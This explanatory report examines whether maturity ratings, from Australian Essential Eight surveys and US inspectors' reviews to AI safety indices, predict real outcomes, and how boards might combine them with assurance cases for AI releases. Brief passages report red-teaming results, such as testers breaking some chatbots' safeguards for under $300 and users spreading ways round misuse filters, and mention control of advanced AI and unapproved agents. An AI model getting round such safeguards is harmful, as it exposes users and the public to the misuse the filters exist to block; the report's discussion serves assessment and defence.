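If ratings on the eight strategies were independent, fewer than 1% of entities would have reached Level 2 on all of them in 2025. In fact, 22% did, so high ratings cluster in the same entities. Well-run entities may do most things well, or entities that rate themselves generously may do so on every strategy. The survey alone can't distinguish these explanations.

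The overall figure, about 40 of the 180 entities, is sensitive to slight exaggeration. If ten of those 40 had overrated themselves on one strategy each, the true share would be about 17%.

#### Checks on the self-ratings

The Australian National Audit Office compared earlier self-assessments with its own findings in *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021). Three of the entities it examined had reported fully implementing at least one of the "Top Four", the half of the Essential Eight that was then mandatory. Two of them had assessed themselves inaccurately. Three entities are too few to estimate how common such errors are across the government, but the result is a good reason not to assume the survey is accurate.

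ASD's experts assessed seven high-priority entities against the Essential Eight in the 2024–25 financial year. That is few compared with the 180 that answered the survey, and high-priority entities may not be typical. ASD's report doesn't compare the experts' findings with those entities' self-assessments. Publishing the difference for the seven combined would help readers interpret the survey without identifying any entity.

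ASD also scans entities' internet-facing systems every quarter, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on their answers. In May 2025, 85% of government email domains had the protection ASD recommends against forged messages. Only 52% of entities had it on at least 90% of their systems, because a few entities run many of the domains. The scans cover email and websites but not the Essential Eight, so ASD can't use them to confirm an entity's maturity level.

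Better checking can make results look worse. In the scans, the share of servers with the recommended website encryption fell by three percentage points over the year to May 2025. ASD attributes this mostly to finding more servers with inadequate encryption, not to a decline on the servers it already knew about. A company's rating may likewise drop when it replaces a self-assessment with a thorough audit, even if its safety hasn't changed.

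#### Changes to the requirements

The largest change in the table came from new requirements. The share of entities at Level 2 for multi-factor authentication fell from 54% to 23% after ASD tightened the model in November 2023. Some entities had relied on biometrics or security questions as extra proof of identity, which no longer counted. TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change* also links the drop to the requirement for phishing-resistant logins.

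When a scale's requirements change, comparing ratings over time requires results under both the old and new requirements. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) could have asked entities in 2024 whether they would have met the old requirements, to separate changes in their security from changes in the scale.

The series may soon end. *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over* (Lisay, 2026) reports that organisations can't convert their existing ratings to the scoring in ASD's new framework, the ASD Essentials. The Australian Computer Society has also warned of "fully effective" ratings that nobody can vouch for. Assessing a sample of entities under both frameworks in the same year would show how the results relate, but not whether either set of ratings predicts break-ins.

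### Studies of software projects

The best evidence that maturity levels predict results comes from software. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one large IT company and estimated that a 1% improvement in process maturity was associated with about 1.6% higher product quality. The extra procedures added work, but having fewer defects to fix removed more. Overall, a 1% improvement in maturity was associated with 0.17% less development effort and a 0.32% shorter development time.

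These effects are modest but useful, and they are evidence against the common complaint that careful processes only slow developers down. However, expressing maturity in percentages treats the levels as quantities, when they are only ranks. All 30 products also came from the same company, where other changes, such as better tools or more experienced staff, could account for part of the improvement.

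In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a major software company to see whether mature processes prevent serious defects or only trivial ones. Severe defects were less likely where processes were more mature. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were unclear or incomplete. The last finding matters for AI because developers often can't say in advance exactly what a model must never do.

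Two studies covered more organisations. In *Quantifying the Effects of Process Improvement on Effort* (2000), Bradford Clark analysed 161 projects and estimated that each additional maturity level reduced development effort by 4% to 11%, after allowing for other influences such as project size. In *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (2000), El Emam and Birk studied how well 56 projects around the world worked out what their software had to do. Projects with more capable processes were more productive, but the evidence was strong only for organisations with more than 50 IT staff. El Emam and Birk suggest that either the scale doesn't suit small organisations or the process matters less in them.

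Together, the four studies make it likely that there is some link between maturity and better software projects, particularly in larger organisations. They are weaker evidence about cause, because companies that invest in their processes may also hire better engineers or turn down impossible deadlines, and researchers can rarely assign companies to maturity levels at random. None of the four compares a profile's lowest level with its average, so they don't show which makes the better overall rating.

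They also measured things that happen often. A software project produces hundreds of defects, and every project takes some effort. But an AI safety control may exist to prevent an event that has never happened at the company.

### Safety culture

Industries such as oil and construction use maturity models to rate safety culture, meaning how seriously an organisation and its staff take safety. The scales often run from organisations that ignore hazards until someone gets hurt to those that constantly look for them. *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* (Goncalves Filho and Waterson, 2018), a review of this work, found that few studies had tested whether the models were reliable or valid, so their popularity with companies is weak evidence that a higher level means fewer accidents.

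Rare accidents make such tests difficult. Suppose factories at a low level have a serious accident once every 50 years on average, and factories at a high level once every 100 years. A researcher who follows 50 factories of each kind for a year would expect one accident in the first group and half an accident in the second. Chance could easily hide or reverse this twofold difference in risk.

Researchers can count minor incidents instead, but the counts depend on people reporting them. In ASD's 2025 survey, only 35% of entities said they reported to ASD at least half of the security incidents they observed. An entity with good monitoring notices more incidents and may report more, so comparing reported incidents could make the safer entity look more dangerous. Planted faults and simulated attacks avoid this problem because the researcher knows how many there were.

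### The inspectors general's review

CIGIE's 2024 review, which reported that about 60% of US federal agencies were rated "effective" each year, also includes a regression. Because the regression uses data on more than 80 agencies a year, it could easily be mistaken for evidence that maturity improves security.

CIGIE used ratings from 2020 to 2022 to examine whether an agency's maturity in five broad functions predicted an "effective" verdict. An agency was 3.32 times more likely to get this verdict if it was rated one level higher for Protect, which covers safeguards such as access controls and training. For Detect, which covers monitoring, it was 3.49 times more likely, based on ratings from 2021 and 2022.

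These multiples almost certainly refer to odds, the usual output of the logistic regression CIGIE used, not probabilities. If an agency has a 60% chance of an "effective" verdict, multiplying that probability by 3.32 would give an impossible 199%. Multiplying its odds of 1.5 (60 to 40) by 3.32 gives about 5, which is a chance of 83%.

More importantly, the same inspectors assign the function levels and decide whether the programme is effective, and they base that decision on the levels. We would therefore expect a strong relationship between the two even if the ratings had nothing to do with security. The regression shows which functions were associated with a favourable verdict, but not whether agencies with that verdict had fewer break-ins.

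The regression doesn't measure agreement between assessors either, because each agency has its own inspector general and CIGIE didn't have two inspectors independently rate the same agency. A lenient inspector might give both high function levels and a favourable verdict, which would strengthen the correlation.

Other figures in the review suggest that verdicts don't always match levels. Small agencies' levels were about 5% higher than large agencies' in every function except Respond, where they were slightly lower, but favourable verdicts were about 45% more common among small agencies. Small differences in level near the pass mark could explain part of this gap. Inspectors can also call a small agency effective at a lower level if its systems are simple. The review doesn't show how much each contributes.

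The 60% figure held steady in 2022, when the number of questions fell from 57 to 20, but favourable verdicts became 12% more common among large agencies and 9% less common among small ones. CIGIE links these changes to the new set of questions.

CIGIE could test whether the ratings predict outcomes by comparing one year's levels with the following year's break-ins, or with the results of simulated attacks by a team that hadn't seen the levels. The incidents need to come after the ratings because, since 2023, inspectors have been allowed to consider recent incidents when assigning ratings. An incident that has already lowered a rating can't count as something the rating predicted.

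### Evidence for AI maturity models

Research on AI maturity models has mostly covered how to build them. Vivek Acharya's *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) presents a five-level model covering 12 areas of governance for companies that run AI agents. According to Telukunta and colleagues, his simulations linked higher maturity to fewer risk incidents and less "agent sprawl", which includes unapproved agents and permissions that keep growing. Naik and colleagues list simulation as the model's only validation.

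A simulation can help a designer work out what a set of assumptions implies, but its author has to specify how the company's practices affect incidents. If the author assumes that checking permissions prevents misuse, simulated companies that check permissions will have less misuse, even if real companies would benefit less or not at all.

A more recent model makes this easy to follow because its formula is short. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, consider employees who use personal accounts with chatbots such as ChatGPT for work. Their five levels run from a simple ban to continuous monitoring, and companies add more of seven kinds of technical control as they move up. One measure is the "gap", the share of the protection described in governance frameworks that a company can't enforce on accounts it doesn't own:

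gap at a level = gap at Level 1 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

| Level | Controls in use | Gap, compared with Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 100% |
| 3: Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 61% |
| 4: Integrated | 6 of 7 | 23% |
| 5: Optimized | 7 of 7 | 10% |

The 90% reduction at Level 5 follows from the 0.9 in the formula. The model also counts a ban as no technical control, so it can't show a ban reducing the gap. In reality, some employees might obey a ban and others might hide what they do. Bello and Hastings say the model shows the direction of the effect, not measured amounts, and they leave testing with real data to future work. They based some inputs on published research and compared the model with four documented incidents, but explaining known incidents is easier than predicting new ones.

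Other studies rely on expert opinion or very few cases. Naik and colleagues describe a security model for AI agents that experts have reviewed but no organisation has yet applied. Another model, for software teams that use AI to write code, is based on one practitioner's experience over four months. A third study comes closer to a statistical test, although it doesn't test a maturity model. Its combined score for agents' cost, speed, accuracy, security and reliability correlated at 0.83 with 15 company specialists' views on whether agents were ready for use, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. As with the federal inspectors, this shows agreement with people's judgement but doesn't show that agents with higher scores fail less often.

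Telukunta and colleagues graded 35 uses of AI agents, and all of them fell into the lowest band, so nobody can use the band to predict which of them will go wrong. A useful test of whether ratings predict outcomes needs agents or companies at several levels, and independent records of what happened afterwards.

Naik and colleagues have specified such a study for AgentStripes but not yet carried it out. They would fix the rules in advance and have at least two independent human experts assess each agent. Other testers, who wouldn't know the assigned levels, would then deliberately make the agents' tools and networks fail and carry out authorized attacks on the agents. Naik and colleagues predict that agents with higher scores will fail less often. They also predict a difference within pairs of agents whose scores earn the same number of stripes when only one agent meets the minimum requirements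 for safeguards. If the agents that don't meet them break their rules at least ten percentage points more often under attack, that would be direct evidence that a strict minimum provides information that an average doesn't.

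## Using maturity ratings in decisions about AI systems

Suppose a developer's board has to decide whether to release a new version of its chatbot, and the only safety information it has is an overall rating of Level 3. If the assessor used the weakest-link rule and the federal definitions, the board can infer that staff consistently follow written procedures for every control on the list, but not whether the chatbot is safe enough to release.

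*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) words that conclusion as a claim that the system will do what its makers intend "without introducing unacceptable risks", throughout its life and within its defined scope. A board that starts from a Level 3 rating must supply at least six steps of reasoning to reach that claim.

| Missing step | Does Level 3 support it? | What the board needs |
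|---|---|---|
| The assessor graded the controls correctly | No | A second assessor, or a recheck of some controls |
| The levels apply to this version of the chatbot | Partly, since staff probably treated it like earlier versions | Records from this release |
| The list covers every serious way the chatbot could cause harm | No | An analysis of hazards |
| Each control works well enough | Hardly | Tests on this version |
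| The controls together leave a tolerable risk | No | Joint tests, and a decision about what is tolerable |
| All this will remain true after the release | Yes, to a fair extent | Monitoring, and a date for the next review |

A board can easily overlook hazard analysis, because a full list of graded controls looks complete. Aviation accidents show why this analysis matters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. Investigators have instead traced such accidents to requirements that didn't deal with every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. An AI developer could likewise be at Level 5 for every control on its list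 and still have no control for a hazard that nobody thought of.

An assessor can't settle what risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

Some decisions need less evidence than others. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. A regulator who uses maturity levels to choose which developers to inspect first can correct a poor choice later. A customer who has 20 employees try out a chatbot can stop after a week. An overall level and the profile behind it may be enough for both decisions. But a board that publishes a model's weights can never get them back, so it should have evidence for all six steps first.

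### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about a system, such as that it will not cause a particular harm. Engineers have long written these cases for critical systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. An overall maturity level expresses neither, whereas a case for an aircraft system might establish that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, with 95% confidence.

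Suppose the board wants to claim that, for six months after its release, the new chatbot will not give a novice significant help in making a pathogen. The case might rest on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Use of a maturity level |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops nearly all dangerous requests | Attacks on the new version by outside testers | None |
| The filter is on in every product | Test requests sent to each product | Slight, because the tests show it directly |
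| Staff will keep the filter on and update it as attacks change | A year of release records, test results and changes | Considerable, because the level summarises these records |
| Nobody will steal the weights and run the model without the filter | Simulated break-ins and access logs | Some, because staff have to keep following the access rules |

A maturity level is most useful as evidence that a control will keep working. A test can show that a filter works on the day of the test, but a year of consistent work is a reason to expect that staff will still be running it properly months later. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the development process as one possible source of evidence, alongside design, prior experience, testing and formal analysis. Established procedures also make test results easier to trust. Bloomfield and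 Rushby consider basic quality procedures and version control a minimum for trusting any system, because people need to know which system the evidence describes.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it. Suppose testers send the filter 1,000 dangerous requests and it stops them all. If these are a random sample of the dangerous requests real users will send, the board can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.3%. With 10,000 dangerous requests a month, up to 30 could still get through. Real attackers will try things the testers didn't, so the true rate may be higher than 0.3%.

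Relying on a maturity level requires a similar inference. An assessor can establish that staff ran every monthly test last year, but the board wants to know whether they will do so next year. The inference is reasonable if the team and its workload stay much the same, but weak if the company is about to halve the team.

#### Doubts and confidence

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, the people who write and review a case also look for "defeaters", which are specific doubts about it. One doubt might be that the filter depends on a single engineer who could leave. Records showing that three other people have retrained the filter would resolve this, and an assessor may already have collected them. Another doubt might be that the testers never tried requests in cipher, which only a new test can resolve, whatever the filter's maturity level.

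Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that some doubts will remain, as long as people know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them. When a board approves a release, it could therefore record which doubts it accepted. If an accident followed, investigators could tell whether the board had taken a known risk or missed one.

A board would gain little by replacing a rating of "Level 3" with a single number for the whole safety case, such as "92% confident". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an attempt to apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The method can produce a probability for the main claim, but its creators say the number means little in absolute terms and is suitable only for comparisons. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using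 Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also holds that no single measurement can express confidence.

An assurance case isn't necessarily better evidence than a maturity level. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias its main dangers, since people who want to release a system tend to find the argument for it convincing. They also think the usual tests of AI models, such as simulated attacks, provide very low confidence, because nobody understands in detail how the models work. People who build the case honestly may therefore conclude that the evidence is too weak for a release. But readers of an assurance case can see which claim lacks support, which an overall maturity level doesn't show.

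Customers need a safety case for their own use of the chatbot. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that people should concentrate on using AI safely within a larger system instead of on making the AI itself safe. The developer's maturity level is the same for a hospital that uses the chatbot to suggest drug doses and a shop that uses it to write product descriptions, but only the hospital has to consider what happens when the chatbot is wrong and a tired nurse believes it.

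### Targets set by risk

Not every control needs the same level, so organisations can set a target for each based on the harm it is meant to prevent, and report each control that falls short. CEDAR-42001 does this for each audit question. Surve and colleagues caution, however, that reaching a target doesn't by itself show that a system is safe.

In the following example, a developer is about to release a highly capable public chatbot. A hotel chain is about to launch a much simpler one, built on a small model whose weights anyone can download, to answer guests' questions.

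| Control | Developer's level | Developer's target | Hotel chain's level | Hotel chain's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Misuse filter | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Incident response | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Protection of users' data | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Lowest level** | **2** | | **2** | |

Both organisations are at Level 2 under the weakest-link rule, but only the developer is below any of its targets. The hotel chain's lowest level is 2, for dangerous-capability tests, where its target is only 1. Anyone can download the model, so more thorough tests by the chain wouldn't keep dangerous knowledge from anybody. The developer is at Level 2 for incident response but needs Level 4, because users could spread a way round the filter within hours.

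The hotel chain can go ahead if the chatbot also does well in its own tests. The developer should postpone the release, or start with a few hundred vetted customers, until its staff can reliably cut off a dangerous user at any hour. Average ratings would be misleading here because the developer's is higher, at 3.3 compared with 2.8 for the hotel chain.

The organisation should list the gaps instead of adding them up, because the steps between levels aren't equal. Someone other than the control's manager should set the target before the assessment. Otherwise, the easiest way to close a gap will be to lower the target. The target also has to change with the system. If the hotel chain lets its chatbot take payments, a Level 3 for protecting users' data may no longer be enough, even though the staff work just as well as before.

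Developers can also link targets to test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this in a safety framework, a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses a measure of danger and a measure of how well its safeguards work, and sets a threshold for each. When the danger reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, or the developer pauses development or deployment.

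For example, a developer might decide that once its model can guide novices through the hardest step in making a pathogen, outside experts must spend 500 hours attacking the filter without getting past it. If they get past it after 40 hours, a Level 4 rating for the team that runs the filter does not justify going ahead. If they fail, the developer still needs a reason to believe that the filter will work next month, which the maturity target is meant to provide.

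### How outsiders grade AI developers

#### The Future of Life Institute's index

Seven experts graded nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

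Each reviewer gave companies a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It used the US grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0. The overall letter grades correspond to scores rounded down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

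The last column of the table applies the weakest-link rule to the published domain grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

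The top grade falls from C+ to D+, Anthropic loses its lead over OpenAI, and the number of failing companies increases from three to six. Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, would get the same F as Mistral.

All nine companies score lowest, or joint lowest, in the Existential Safety domain. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, and its safety research and support for outside researchers. Under the weakest-link rule, each company's overall rating would therefore equal its Existential Safety rating. That would suit a regulator concerned about losing control of advanced AI, since a good whistleblowing policy can't make up for having no plan to keep control. It would be much less useful to a company choosing a chatbot to draft letters. Both can look up the domain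 they care about, because the institute publishes the ratings for every domain.

The letter grades also hide differences. An F covers any score below 0.7, so the six companies with an F for Existential Safety may not be equally bad. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers agreed.

The index reflects what companies disclose and promise as well as what they do. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Other indicators use results from safety benchmarks or the record of real incidents. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also couldn't assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because they rarely disclose this.

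*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), from the trade news site eWEEK, makes the same distinction for buyers. The grades don't certify how safely a particular model works in use, so buyers should also ask for current evaluation results, any independent tests, and the supplier's incident procedures.

Direct tests can separate companies that have the same grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C overall, but FAR.AI found a clear difference between them when it attacked the safeguards of four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while FAR.AI broke those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each.

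#### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI grades only written commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, such as whether the company states how much risk it will accept. They then calculated weighted averages of the criteria. The four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work) count equally.

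For some criteria, companies can meet the same objective in different ways, and the researchers count the better one. For instance, a company can get full marks for thorough evaluations by outsiders even if its own are weak. Barlow and Wu's rule similarly gives credit when either of two controls is enough.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment found for each criterion would score 51%. The table shows how seven of the 12 companies would score overall if their lowest dimension score replaced the average.

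| Company | Overall score | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% (analysis) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% (analysis) |
| G42 | 24% | 17% (identification) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% (governance) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% (governance) |
| xAI | 16% | 5% (treatment) |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% (analysis) |

OpenAI would overtake Anthropic because OpenAI's framework is more even. xAI's overall score is twice Cohere's, but it would drop to Cohere's level because it commits to very little about how it would reduce the risks it identifies. The lowest score matters here because a company that describes dangers well but has few plans for dealing with them hasn't offered much protection.

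A high score still wouldn't show that a company keeps its promises or that the promises are good. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well for having danger thresholds but set them so high that they never trigger action.

The two gradings rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Meta is one point ahead in SaferAI's study but well behind in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, where Google DeepMind lost marks for vague wording. The gradings aren't fully independent, since the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading.

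### What to publish with a rating

Assurance cases are often very long, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to give users a short statement of why a system is safe, where to use it and how. An organisation that publishes a maturity rating should add a similar statement, because a number on its own is easy to misread. The statement for the developer with the incident response gap might contain the following.

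| Item | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Tests 4, filter 4, incident response 2, data protection 3 | Readers worry about different harms and can check the controls that matter to them |
| Binding control | Incident response, because the weekend team has never practised | Readers can judge whether the weakness affects them, and managers know what to fix |
| System version | Chatbot 5.1 with filter 3.0 | A filter that was good enough for the old model may not be for the new one |
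| Date | Assessment finished on 3 November 2026 | Readers can find out what has changed since then |
| Assessor | An outside firm, paid by the developer | Readers can consider whether the assessor has a stake in the result |
| Evidence strength | Independent tests of the filter, company records for everything else | A level based on documents deserves less trust than one based on tests |
| Expiry | 3 May 2027, or when the model changes | Old ratings otherwise stay on websites long after they have stopped being true |

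SaferAI's study shows why the version and date matter. Its 34% score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic issued version 3 in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has since called on the company to restore the commitments on pausing that it weakened in that version. A reader who saw only the score might credit Anthropic with the earlier, stronger commitments. AgentStripes avoids this problem by rating a single released version of an agent.

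It also matters who does the assessing, and Stelling and colleagues set a good example by disclosing that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. That doesn't make the score wrong, but readers may want to check the published reasons for G42's marks. The Future of Life Institute similarly asks companies about their outside testers, including whether the testers have financial ties to the company or a role in its governance.

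A fixed expiry date is simple to enforce, but a rating can become outdated much sooner. The organisation should therefore also name the events that end it early, such as a new model, a different filter, a serious incident or the departure of the team that runs a vital control. After such an event, staff can often reassess only the affected controls. Until they do, the organisation should list those controls as "not currently rated" and withdraw the overall level. If it could keep using the old level, it would have little reason to pay for a new assessment, especially if it expected a worse result.
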